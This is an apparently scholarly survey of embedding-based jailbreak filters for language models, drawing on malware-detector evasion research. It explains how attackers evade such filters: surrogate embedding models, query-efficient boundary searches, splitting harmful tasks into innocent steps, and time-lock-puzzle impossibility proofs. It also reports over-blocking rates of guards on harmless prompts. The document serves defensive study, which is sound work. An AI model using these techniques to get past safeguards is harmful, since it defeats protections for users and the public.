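The developers also ran the filter in front of three language models and counted successful jailbreaks. The count fell by an average of 96% on the first collection and 19% on Aegis 2.0. The filter can't have had a 1% false positive rate when it achieved the 96% reduction because, judging by the counts, it blocked at least 97% of the harmful prompts in several of those runs, several times the share it caught in the table. Its threshold must have been much looser, so it would also have blocked many harmless prompts.

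Rzepka and colleagues tested translation against an allowlist, where it has the opposite effect. They translated 34 unwanted questions into English and gave them to filters trained on Japanese. The centroid filter refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the embedding model, and the SVM filter refused at least 97%. The researchers credit the best results to good alignment between languages, but poor alignment would also lead to refusals, because questions in an unfamiliar language would land far from the permitted ones. With an embedding model trained only on Japanese, both filters refused all 34 questions. A better test of alignment would be whether the filters accept English questions about export controls.

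### A small filter in front of a large model

The embedding model in *Reflex-Guard* has 33 million parameters, while the language models that such filters protect often have billions. This creates a semantic gap, because the larger model can interpret texts that the smaller one cannot. *Reflex-Guard* reports that encoded prompts resemble harmless text in the embedding space unless the filter decodes them first. Much larger filters have the same problem. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models (language models that moderate prompts and outputs) and found that encoding made harmful prompts harder to detect.

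*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with harm. For harmful prompts, the average rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32 in every model tested, while for harmless prompts it stayed near zero. If a large model needs that many layers to recognise a disguised request, a small embedding model used as a filter may never recognise it.

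Using a larger guard model isn't enough, however. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps that each look innocent and gave the steps to guard models. From the first step alone, no guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks. With all the steps, the best guard flagged 27%. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, flagged 17%, 15% and 16%. The paper attributes the weak results to the guards' training data, which seems right, since the largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, despite being 13 times the size.

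A developer could in principle close the gap between a PDF detector and a PDF reader by giving both the same parser. The nearest equivalent for text is a filter that uses the target model's own activations, so that it would at least work from the same interpretation as the model. The filter would still have to classify that interpretation as harmful or harmless, and the activations can accurately encode what a request means without encoding that it is dangerous.

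### Harmless questions close to disallowed ones

The properties that make an embedding insensitive to intent also produce false positives. A toxicologist and a poisoner ask about the same substances, sometimes in identical words, in which case no filter that examines only the text can distinguish them. In Maiorca and colleagues' terms, this part of the error is feature vulnerability, which retraining cannot remove.

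Researchers measure over-blocking with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest contains questions such as how to "kill" a computer process, and OR-Bench is a larger set of such prompts. The table collects measurements from 2026. Arbiter, from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), is a language model that generates reasoning before it gives a verdict. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that plugs into a larger model and compares it with two other guards, NExT-Guard and SIREN. The last figure comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026).

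| Guard | Harmless prompts | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% |
| PGuard, best version | XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1% |
| PGuard, other versions | XSTest and OR-Bench | 13.6% to 15.4% |
| NExT-Guard | XSTest and OR-Bench | 17.4% |
| SIREN | XSTest and OR-Bench | 22.4% |
| Guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 100 matched harmless prompts | 26% |

The 26% includes the 8% of prompts that the language model refused without any guard. In the same paper, whole stacks of safeguards left more than 80% of these harmless prompts unanswered, and in one case 99% of a sample from OR-Bench.

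These prompts are unusually hard, so the rates overstate what most users experience. On ordinary text traffic, PGuard's versions blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless prompts and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses. Arbiter reached an F1 score of 96 on the same test, which suggests that safety does not inevitably require over-blocking.

All of these guards are based on language models. The embedding blocklist in the codebook study did much worse on its own test data. At the threshold that best balanced its errors in English, it caught 78% of harmful prompts in the first collection and flagged 28% of harmless ones. On Aegis 2.0, it caught 50% of harmful prompts and flagged 29% of harmless ones.

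Storing more examples doesn't solve the problem. When the filter used all of the stored prompts instead of a quarter of them, apparently with the same threshold, it caught 98% of the harmful English prompts in the first collection, up from 95%. But it also flagged 80% of harmless prompts, up from 63%.

Ignoring dangerous-sounding words would help only partly. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined harmless online comments that GPT-4o wrongly called toxic, and roughly half of them contained no offensive term. The paper looks for an explanation in the comments' meaning and context. An embedding that groups texts by subject is likely to cause the same kind of mistake.

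### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Several papers claim to prove that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls into a given category, unless the category contains all behaviours or none. Prompts and completions can contain programs, so no filter can judge all of them correctly. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory.

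Their other proof covers texts of limited length. Suppose a filter blocks a dangerous text $b$ and allows a soup recipe $a$. The user may have told the model to use a code that swaps $a$ and $b$, in which case the recipe conveys the dangerous text. A filter that must block every encoding the user can decode therefore has to block the recipe too. The same reasoning applies to every other text, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

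The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter doesn't know the code. The first assumption is more plausible now than in 2023, because current models routinely write and run programs. The second can fail, because a filter that examines the prompt may find the instructions for the code. A code that turns a soup recipe into a dangerous text has to contain the dangerous text, so a user who can specify it already has what they want. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually can't know in advance which outputs the filter permits, and so would use general methods such as encryption. But encrypted text looks like gibberish, so an allowlist would block it.

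Their paper makes the more practical point that someone who knows how the parts of a malicious program fit together can request each part separately and combine the harmless answers. No single message then clearly belongs to $M$, so even a perfect embedding of single messages would not help.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, close the gibberish loophole. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of work to solve. In the standard version, the solver must compute

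$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut, and everyone else has to square a number $t$ times in a row.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a request, hides it in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt, and locks the key in a puzzle that takes time to solve. A model with enough computing time can recover the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to every filter that runs in polynomial time. A related theorem applies to filters that check the model's completions, even if they are more powerful than the model.

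The proof shows that at least one language model exists that no fast filter can protect. It doesn't show that any model in use is like this, because the model in the proof has to find and solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but point out that some attacks that once seemed artificial later caused real losses, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency. The theorem about completions also depends on a specially constructed definition of harm.

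Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgment. They use this to argue against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to monitor AI agents with a separate AI that has no goals of its own. Bengio's group agrees that such a monitor would have to be as intelligent as the agent. Ball and colleagues reply that nobody would then need the untrusted agent. This doesn't follow if the two do different jobs, since a developer may want an agent that acts and a monitor that only predicts what the agent's actions would cause.

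Embedding filters certainly meet the assumption that the filter is much weaker than the model. But added keywords and ordinary variety in harmful requests already defeat some filters without a time-lock puzzle. The impossibility proofs, like Fogla and Lee's proof about blending, describe only the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee but give little indication of how often a good filter would fail.

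## What an attacker can observe and control, for prompts and for completions

Even if an attacker knows that a disguised text exists, they still have to find it. Wagner and Soto's attacker could rebuild most of the detector and search that copy without sending anything to the target. Someone facing an embedding filter may know the embedding model, but usually has to guess the stored examples and the threshold, and can check those guesses only by submitting texts.

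| What the attacker wants to know | Older detectors | Embedding filters |
|---|---|---|
| How the detector represents an item | pH's source code and most of PDFrate's features were public | Often a public embedding model, though a hosted service may not name it |
| The stored examples | A similar machine, observed traffic or a public collection gave a close copy | Private, unless the developer took them from published collections |
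| The threshold | Often unknown, but an attack could aim well inside it | Usually private, and the right value differs between models |
| The result of each try | Exact scores from PDFrate | Usually only whether the text got through |
| Whether the item still does its harm | Run it and see | Read the reply, if the filter lets one through |

The embedding model corresponds to the features that were most important to keep secret in PDFrate, but developers of embedding filters often build on models that anyone can download. NVIDIA's JailbreakDetect is even more exposed, because anyone who obtains its container can test prompts on the detector itself without needing a surrogate.

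### One embedding model as a surrogate for another

If the developer keeps the name of the embedding model secret, the attacker has to build the surrogate on a different one. How useful the surrogate is then depends on how similarly the two models arrange texts.

Raw vectors from different embedding models usually can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that pairs of models gave the same text. For most pairs, the average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, about what two random directions would give. They then trained a network, vec2vec, to translate one model's embeddings into another's. It learned from a million embeddings per model but never received two embeddings of the same text. After translation, the average cosine similarity rose to between 0.74 and 0.92 across 20 pairings. The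 translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases.

This is good evidence that text embedding models share a lot of structure, but the structure is less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. When Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to patient records, the share of correct matches for one pairing fell to 1%, although the average cosine was still 0.82. The target model, E5, places most texts close together, so a high cosine is weak evidence of a correct match. On the original data, a simpler method that almost never found the right match also reached 0.83 with E5.

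An attacker could rarely use vec2vec on a filter, because vec2vec needs many vectors from the unknown model and a filter's users never see any. The attacker would have to rely on their own model and the filter's model agreeing, without translation, about which texts are similar.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2024) measured how closely 19 text embedding models agree, including three commercial ones from OpenAI and Cohere. Most pairs scored as very similar on an overall measure. But when each model retrieved the ten passages nearest to a query, most pairs had fewer than seven passages in common (a Jaccard similarity below 0.5). A few models agreed more closely, such as bge-large and two others with the same vector length.

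The high overall similarity may be partly an artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that such measures rise with network size, and that after correcting for this, models still match in which items are neighbours but show little convergence in their overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this contrast between local and global structure. It found that models increasingly match in which items are connected at both scales, but match much less in the distances between items.

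To test distances, they gave each connection that two models shared a weight of

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln d_X - \ln d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the rescaled distances in the two models and $\tau$ sets the tolerance (here it is not a filter's threshold). The agreement weakened as they lowered $\tau$ from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. At 0.01, a 1% difference in distance already cuts the weight to 0.37. An attacker rarely needs such precision, so the result exaggerates how much a surrogate would mislead. You and colleagues also studied models of images, video and text, not pairs of text embedding models.

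These studies suggest that an attacker can use a surrogate to learn roughly which texts lie near one another, but not where a filter's threshold falls. Typical cosines between unrelated texts differ so much between models that a text's score under one model is a poor guide to whether another would flag it. None of the studies tested this directly by disguising texts against one embedding model and counting how many pass a filter built on another.

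### What private examples and hidden scores withhold

An attacker who knows the embedding model but not the stored examples has to leave a margin. Let $s$ be a stored example, $g$ the attacker's guess at it and $x$ the disguised text. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality:

$$\angle(x,g) - \angle(g,s) \;\leq\; \angle(x,s) \;\leq\; \angle(x,g) + \angle(g,s).$$

Suppose the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.85, which is an angle of 31.8 degrees, and the attacker's guess is within 20 degrees of the real example. To be certain of leaving a blocklist's cap, the attacker needs a text more than 51.8 degrees from the guess. To be certain of landing in an allowlist's cap, the attacker needs one within 11.8 degrees of the guess. If the guess could be off by more than 31.8 degrees, no text is certain to pass the allowlist.

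By this calculation, secrecy helps an allowlist more, but an allowlist's contents are easier to guess. An attacker can guess that a chatbot about export controls accepts questions about export controls, and Rzepka and colleagues got many unwanted questions past such filters by using a few randomly chosen terms from that subject. A blocklist can hold examples that nobody outside the company would think of, though this advantage shrinks if the developer fills the blocklist from published jailbreak collections.

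*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect that uncertainty about a classifier's decision boundary slows an attacker down. It places attackers on a scale from no knowledge of the classifier to full knowledge, according to how many queries they are allowed. It proves a lower bound on the queries an attacker needs to do about as well as someone with full knowledge. The bound depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, a measure of how unpredictable the boundary is. Keeping a filter's examples private should raise that entropy, and publishing them would remove most of it.

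The filter's response also affects what an attacker can learn. From an error message like Kong's, the sender can tell that the filter, not the language model, stopped the message. If the model declines instead, as in LMQL's guide, the filter's decision can look like an ordinary refusal. The attacker then can't tell whether to move the text's embedding or change the request itself.

### How many queries an evasion needs

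Xu and colleagues' search for evasive PDF files used exact scores, and they suggested that hiding the scores might make the search infeasible. In a well-known theoretical result, however, yes-or-no answers are enough. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied attackers who learn about a linear classifier by querying it, because they considered it unrealistic to assume perfect knowledge. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended this to any classifier whose flagged set or accepted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it.

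The attacker starts with a flagged item $x^A$ that they would like to use and an accepted item $x^-$. The cost of replacing $x^A$ with another item $x$ is

$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} c_d \, |x_d - x^A_d|,$$

where $D$ is the number of features and $c_d$ the price of changing feature $d$ by one unit. The attacker wants an accepted item that costs at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as much as the cheapest one.

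Suppose the flagged set is convex and there are two features, each with a weight of 1, so that an item's distance from $x^A$ is the sum of the absolute changes to its features. The items within distance $C$ form a diamond around $x^A$, with only one feature changed at each of its four corners. If the classifier flags all four corners, it must flag the whole diamond, because every point in it is a mixture of the corners. Any evasion must then be farther away than $C$. If the classifier accepts a corner, the attacker has an evasion at distance $C$. Either result narrows the range that contains the smallest evasion distance. If that range is 1 to 16, the attacker tries 4, and then 8 if the classifier flags all the corners.

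With $D$ features there are $2D$ corners. If the initial range runs from $C^+$ to $C^-$, the number of rounds is

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2 (1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil.$$

For a range of 1 to 16 and a tolerance of 10%, that takes five rounds. In 384 dimensions, the search needs at most $2 \times 384 \times 5 = 3{,}840$ queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version for large $L$ and prove that every method needs at least $D$ queries in the worst case. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary, which can take exponentially many queries for a general convex set.

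When the accepted set is convex instead, an evasion may lie away from all the corners. Nelson and colleagues use a random search that repeatedly cuts the accepted region down, and the number of queries grows roughly as $D^5$. Before constants and logarithms, that is 3.2 million queries in 20 dimensions and about $8 \times 10^{12}$ in 384, so an attack that needs only polynomially many queries may still be impractical.

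The result also depends on how the attacker measures cost. For ordinary straight-line distance and a convex flagged set, Nelson and colleagues prove that the worst case needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries, or about $10^{145}$ for 384 dimensions and a tolerance of 10%. The sum of separate changes is a natural cost for an email filter that counts words, since a spammer can add or delete one word at a time. It is a poor fit for embeddings, where nobody can change one number and leave the other 383 alone.

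### Which embedding filters meet the conditions

A blocklist with a single centroid and a cosine threshold has a convex flagged set, because the vectors of any length within the threshold angle of the centroid form a cone, and a cone narrower than a half-space is convex. The accepted set of a single-centroid allowlist is convex for the same reason. Logistic regression on embeddings and a comparison of two centroids both divide the space with a flat boundary, so their flagged and accepted sets are both convex. The exponential bound is too pessimistic for a single cone because it covers worst-case convex sets, while the boundary of a cone in 384 dimensions depends on at most 385 numbers, the coordinates of the centroid and the threshold.

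A blocklist with many examples generally meets neither condition. If two stored examples are 80 degrees apart and each has a cap of 31.8 degrees, the filter accepts a text halfway between them because it is 40 degrees from each, so the flagged set isn't convex. The accepted set isn't convex either, because the filter accepts texts on opposite sides of a cap but flags the one in the middle. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and neural networks usually have irregular boundaries too.

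An attacker may still be able to evade a filter that fails the conditions, but without the guarantee that this method finds an evasion with close to the smallest possible change. If a harmful text lies in an isolated cap, the flagged region around it is convex, and the other caps matter only if the search reaches them. Xu and colleagues evaded a random forest and an RBF SVM without that guarantee.

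The larger problem with applying the theorem to text is that it assumes a continuous space in which the attacker can query any point. A text filter accepts only strings of words, and most points in the embedding space aren't the embedding of any string. Each corner query would require a text whose embedding differs from the original's in a single number. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real queries must be legitimate objects, that inverting the feature map is generally difficult, and that the feedback may be noisy or incomplete. Thousands of queries clustered around one harmful text would also be conspicuous, so the defender might detect the probing.

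The result is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate. A developer can't assume that hiding scores and examples is enough, because hiding them wouldn't protect a simple filter in a continuous space. Text is discrete, and how much protection that adds is unknown.

### Influencing a completion without writing it

A filter on completions puts the attacker in a different position. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, define success for a system with a filter at each end. Let $P$ be the prompt, $R$ the model's completion, $F$ a filter that returns 1 when it flags a text, and $J$ a judge that returns 1 when the completion meets the harmful goal $G$. The attacker needs

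$$F(P) = 0, \qquad F(R) = 0, \qquad J(R, G) = 1,$$

but chooses only $P$.

The closest parallel in intrusion detection is the attacker who tricked sendmail into misusing its own features without controlling its system calls. A person prompting a language model has more influence, because the model follows instructions about the subject, length and style of its answer. But those instructions must pass the prompt filter, and a request to disguise the answer may look suspicious.

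Because attackers control completions only indirectly, they also learn less from a completion filter's decisions. An attacker at least knows which text a prompt filter blocked, but usually sees neither the answer a completion filter blocked nor its score. If both filters produce the same message, the attacker may not know which one blocked the request. The attacker could test the attack on an open model, but a different model would write different completions.

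Completions do give the attacker some advantages. The target model often writes better than the attacker, and it can produce a different completion each time it receives the same prompt. If 5% of completions were both harmful and able to pass the filter, and the tries were independent, 20 tries would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Harmless padding also has fewer drawbacks for the attacker in a completion than in a prompt.

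Disguised text must still be useful to its reader. A prompt only has to be clear to the model, but a completion has to give a person information correct and complete enough to act on. A vague answer may pass the filter because it has lost the details that made it dangerous. The completion also need not resemble the prompt, so a disguise that works on one filter may not work on the other.

### Jailbreaks against complete pipelines

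Xin and colleagues tested how much it helps to filter both prompts and completions. They collected 417 harmful prompts in ten categories and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran ten published jailbreak techniques against seven language models, five with open weights plus GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, though not every technique against every model. They then applied six filters to the resulting prompts and all but one of them to the completions. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had succeeded.

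The table gives the share of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts that each filter flagged, and the share of jailbreak prompts it caught before they reached GPT-4o. The last column gives the range across eight techniques, from the most evasive to the least.

| Filter | Ordinary harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Jailbreak prompts for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 10% to 76% |
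| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 38% to 95% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 99% to 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 24% to 100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% to 97% |
| o3 (a general reasoning model) | 99% | 14% | 94% to 100% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique, and that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks do in practice. PromptGuard's results don't support that conclusion, because at the setting they used it flagged every harmless prompt as well. The conclusion still holds because o3 let no more than 4% of any technique's attempts on GPT-4o past both checks. However, o3 also wrongly flagged one in seven harmless prompts, and it took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per sample. The harmless prompts were difficult to classify, such as a request for the history of bomb technology, so o3's false positive rate on everyday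 traffic would probably be lower.

Checking the completion clearly helped in some cases. For one technique aimed at GPT-4o, LlamaGuard caught 39% of the prompts and 85% of the completions, and 13% of attempts passed both checks. If misses on prompts and completions had been independent, 9% would have passed both ($0.61 \times 0.15$). The disguise on the prompt mostly did not carry over to the completion.

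The pass rates count every attempt that neither check flagged, even if the model refused or gave a useless answer. One technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on Llama 2 but had a pass rate of 57% with OpenAI's filter, so most of those passes can't have been successful attacks. Some entries also contradict each other. PromptGuard is listed as catching 99% of one technique's prompts for GPT-4o and letting 29% of the same attempts through.

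The main limitation is that Xin and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the filters. They ran each technique's official implementation, which tries to overcome the target model's own safety training. Even the technique called "Adaptive" adapts to the target model, not the filter. Xin and colleagues say that most of the techniques were not designed to bypass filters, and that a limited budget kept them from making large numbers of attempts. The results are good evidence that a filter stops people who reuse published jailbreaks. They are little evidence that it stops someone who revises a prompt in response to the filter, just as Hidost's success against PDF files made to evade PDFrate was little evidence that it could stop files made to evade Hidost. The target models are also old. The newest was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, although Xin and colleagues published the final version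 of the paper in July 2026.

None of the six filters compares text embeddings. GradSafe comes closest, since it also applies a threshold to a cosine similarity. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, calculates how a language model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely, and compares the direction of that change with a direction typical of unsafe prompts. On ordinary prompts it was nearly as accurate as LlamaGuard. Against jailbreaks meant for GPT-4o, it caught 15% or less of the prompts from five of the eight techniques, including one from which it caught none. The techniques had not been tuned to evade GradSafe.

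## Defences and what they cost

A defence against evasion should shrink the acceptance set $A$ where it overlaps the goal set $M$, without affecting ordinary items. Researchers tested most of the following defences on malware detectors, and for some it is unclear whether the developer of an embedding filter could make the same change.

### Adding examples of known attacks

The simplest response to a new attack is to add it to the filter's known examples. A blocklist then blocks any input whose embedding is close enough to the new example, which stops that attack and its close variants. Retraining a classifier on new examples expands the region it classifies as harmful in the directions the attack used.

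PDFrate's developers tried to prepare for evasion by altering some of the malicious training files to resemble their own test attack, which overwrites important features. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this "vaccination" and found that it worked against the expected attack, but the vaccinated detector's accuracy fell below 10% against their own mimicry attack. Vaccinating with the mimicry attack restored the protection, so the method works if the defender guesses the attack correctly, which Šrndić and Laskov consider unrealistic.

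*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* repeated the exercise with a stronger attack, the automated search of Xu and colleagues. The researchers ran the search on 40 malicious files, added the evasive versions to the training data, retrained the detector and started again. After ten rounds, they tested the detector on 100 other files. For the version of Hidost that Xu's group had evaded, the share of files for which the search failed rose from 16% to 96%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. (Xu's group had put the starting figure at 0%, but their program contained a bug that gave the detector the wrong feature vectors.)

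This protection was also specific to one attack. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose which features to add, evaded most of the retrained detectors every time, even though it cannot delete or replace objects as the search can. The researchers applied MalGAN to feature vectors without building the files, though adding objects to a PDF is fairly easy.

Recent work on language-model filters puts more emphasis on speed. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a language model writes variants of each jailbreak the developer has observed. The developer can use them to refit a logistic regression on prompt embeddings, fine-tune a guard model, or show the guard the five examples most similar to a new prompt. The variants should help against rewordings of a known attack, but they all derive from attacks the developer has already seen. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that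 monitors live traffic for new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harm. Each time it confirms one, it updates the small language model that serves as the filter.

How often a filter needs updating depends on how fast attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts and measured its performance over the next nine. The detector got worse, although its error rates stayed fairly low. Paying people to label new prompts every week would be expensive, so the detector also labelled new traffic itself and was retrained on those labels. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the retraining to keep up. It might not work against a successful mimicry attack, because the detector would label the disguised prompts harmless and then be retrained on those wrong labels.

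Adding new examples to an embedding blocklist takes little effort but can cause false positives, as happened when the blocklist in the codebook study grew fourfold.

### Enclosing the harmless class more tightly

A developer can instead draw the boundary around harmless examples and flag everything outside it. An attacker then has to make harmful content resemble the harmless examples, rather than just differ from known harmful ones. In the Flash study's terms, a tight boundary removes blind spots but not overlap.

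An allowlist causes false alarms, especially for a general assistant, whose users may ask about products that did not exist when the developer collected the examples. Suppose an allowlist covers 98% of harmless prompts and catches every harmful one. On a service that receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, it would raise about 21,000 alarms a day, and fewer than 5% would be correct.

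A milder version might be practical, in which a two-sided filter also requires a minimum similarity to some harmless example. It would then reject texts that resemble neither its harmful nor its harmless examples. The minimum could be low, because in 384 dimensions a cosine of 0.3 is about six times the standard deviation of the cosine between random vectors, and would exclude nearly all random directions. But a low minimum only works if unrelated texts have cosines near zero, and in many embedding models they don't. A developer could also send the rejected texts to a slower check instead of blocking them.

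### Features an attack cannot do without

Fonts helped PDFrate recognise harmless files, but malware works equally well with fonts added. A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malware. In a PDF file, one example is the path from the action that runs when the file opens to the JavaScript code it starts. The conserved-features study found eight such features among the 6,087 that Hidost recorded. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to pick the eight features that best separated malicious files from harmless ones, only three were conserved.

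A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted Xu's search completely, but it was poor at ordinary detection. At a false positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of malicious files, compared with 14% for checking only whether a file contained JavaScript. One reason the eight features separate malicious from harmless files poorly is that many harmless files have them too.

The researchers got better results by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make a simulated attacker more realistic. The simulated attacker starts from a malicious file's vector $x_M$ and solves

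$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda \|x - x_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every conserved feature } i,$$

where $f$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets the price of each change. The developer adds the resulting vectors to the training data as malicious, retrains and repeats, without having to build any files. The table shows the share of 100 test files for which Xu's search then failed. The second row is a later version of Hidost that merges paths with similar meanings, and the last two rows are versions of the Mimicus copy of PDFrate.

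| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on files from the search | Retrained on altered vectors | Altered vectors with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 6,087 paths | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, 961 paths | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate copy, numerical values | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFrate copy, presence or absence only | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

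Holding the conserved features fixed probably helped Hidost because an unrestricted simulated attacker can delete the parts that make a file malicious. Retraining on the resulting feature vectors teaches the detector to flag harmless files. This retraining also lowered the detection rate when the researchers allowed very few false positives, and holding the conserved features fixed reduced that loss.

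The protection also worked better against other attacks than retraining on the search's files did. MalGAN failed every time against the detectors in the last column. Another attack disguised the keywords that the PDFrate copy looked for, so the copy no longer registered the conserved features. This attack always defeated a detector that used only those features, but the retrained detector still caught 98% of the files. Reverse mimicry remained a problem for Hidost, because the hidden JavaScript could sit on a path that Hidost did not record.

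The last row suggests a less demanding defence for some detectors. Recording only whether each feature was present stopped Xu's search without retraining, perhaps because an attacker gains nothing by adding a second font. A strengthened mimicry attack still evaded the modified detector with some files.

An embedding has no conserved features in this sense, since changing one word can alter every number in it. A developer could add conserved features alongside the embedding for particular kinds of harm. The study suggests links and attachments for spam, and specific commands for attacks on databases. A completion that supplies working malware must also contain code. For most harmful requests, however, the conserved part is the meaning. The closest equivalent of this defence is to generate many rewordings of a request, keep only those that a capable language model still interprets as the original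 request, and train the filter on them. Its success would depend on how varied those rewordings are.

### Spreading weight over many features

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) changes how the detector DREBIN combines its features. DREBIN records whether an Android app contains each of many components and flags the app if a linear score is zero or more. An attacker who knows the weights changes the features with the largest weights first. Changing $K$ features lowers the score by at most $K$ times the largest absolute weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a version called Sec-SVM, whose weights must all stay within a fixed range.

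The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If both gave an app a score of 4, two changes could be enough to evade the ordinary detector, but evading Sec-SVM would take at least nine.

In the experiment, with false positives at 1%, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, while Sec-SVM's fell to the same level after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary detector. It also needs many features with similar weights, which makes it harder for a person to see why it flagged an app.

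Another version used only an app's manifest, a file that declares the app's components and permissions and from which an attacker can't easily remove entries. It did much worse on ordinary malware, as the conserved features did when used alone.

Spreading weight evenly across features makes each change less valuable to an attacker but does not limit how many changes the attacker can make. After enough changes, the mimicry attack gave malicious apps almost the same feature vectors as harmless ones. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two well, and that the problem is in the features.

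The idea carries over poorly to embeddings because it protects against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, while rewording a text changes all the numbers in its embedding a little. If rewording moves a text a distance $r$ in embedding space, a linear classifier's score can fall by at most $r\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Standard SVM training and the usual form of logistic regression already keep that length small. A developer might gain more by spreading influence across more words, since adding five terms was enough to get many questions past the filters that Rzepka and colleagues tested.

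### Disagreement as a warning

PDFrate's developers later proposed a defence that doesn't change the detector at all. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, used the votes of the 1,000 trees in PDFrate's random forest as a measure of confidence. If $v$ is the share of trees that classify a file as malicious, their agreement is

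$$a = 2\,|v - 0.5|.$$

A file with 80% of the votes has an agreement of 0.6. The detector returns "uncertain" when agreement is below 0.5, which means the file has between 25% and 75% of the votes.

The test used 12,000 files submitted to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in the year after PDFrate's last training. It also used 100 disguised files from an attacker who knew the features and the algorithm but not the training data.

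| Agreement required | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | All files left uncertain | Disguised files that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57% | 0.22% | 0% | 84% |
| 30% | 2.13% | 0.13% | 1.88% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.58% | 0.08% | 3.68% | 7% |
| 80% | 0.75% | 0.02% | 22.6% | 0% |

The reduction from 84% to 7% is large for a method that needs no new data. Somebody still has to deal with the uncertain files, even though PDFrate would have classified about two thirds of them correctly at the 50% setting. The method also depends on the quality of the detector. An older version of PDFrate with a smaller training set left 18.9% of ordinary files uncertain and still missed 14% of the malicious ones.

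PDFrate's accuracy hardly declined over the year, unlike that of the jailbreak detector in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Smutz and Stavrou suspect that few people were actively trying to evade PDFrate.

An attacker who knew the features, training data and algorithm got 33 of 100 files past the older version, even with the 50% rule. That attack sought the lowest score it could get by imitating a few dozen harmless files. A persistent search like Xu's could continue until fewer than 25% of the trees classified the file as malicious. The trees also disagree only if some of them detect a sign of harm. When the malicious PDF was compressed and placed inside a harmless one, 81 of 100 files passed even the newer version, because PDFrate never examined the hidden file. Once Smutz and Stavrou extracted it, both versions recognised it easily.

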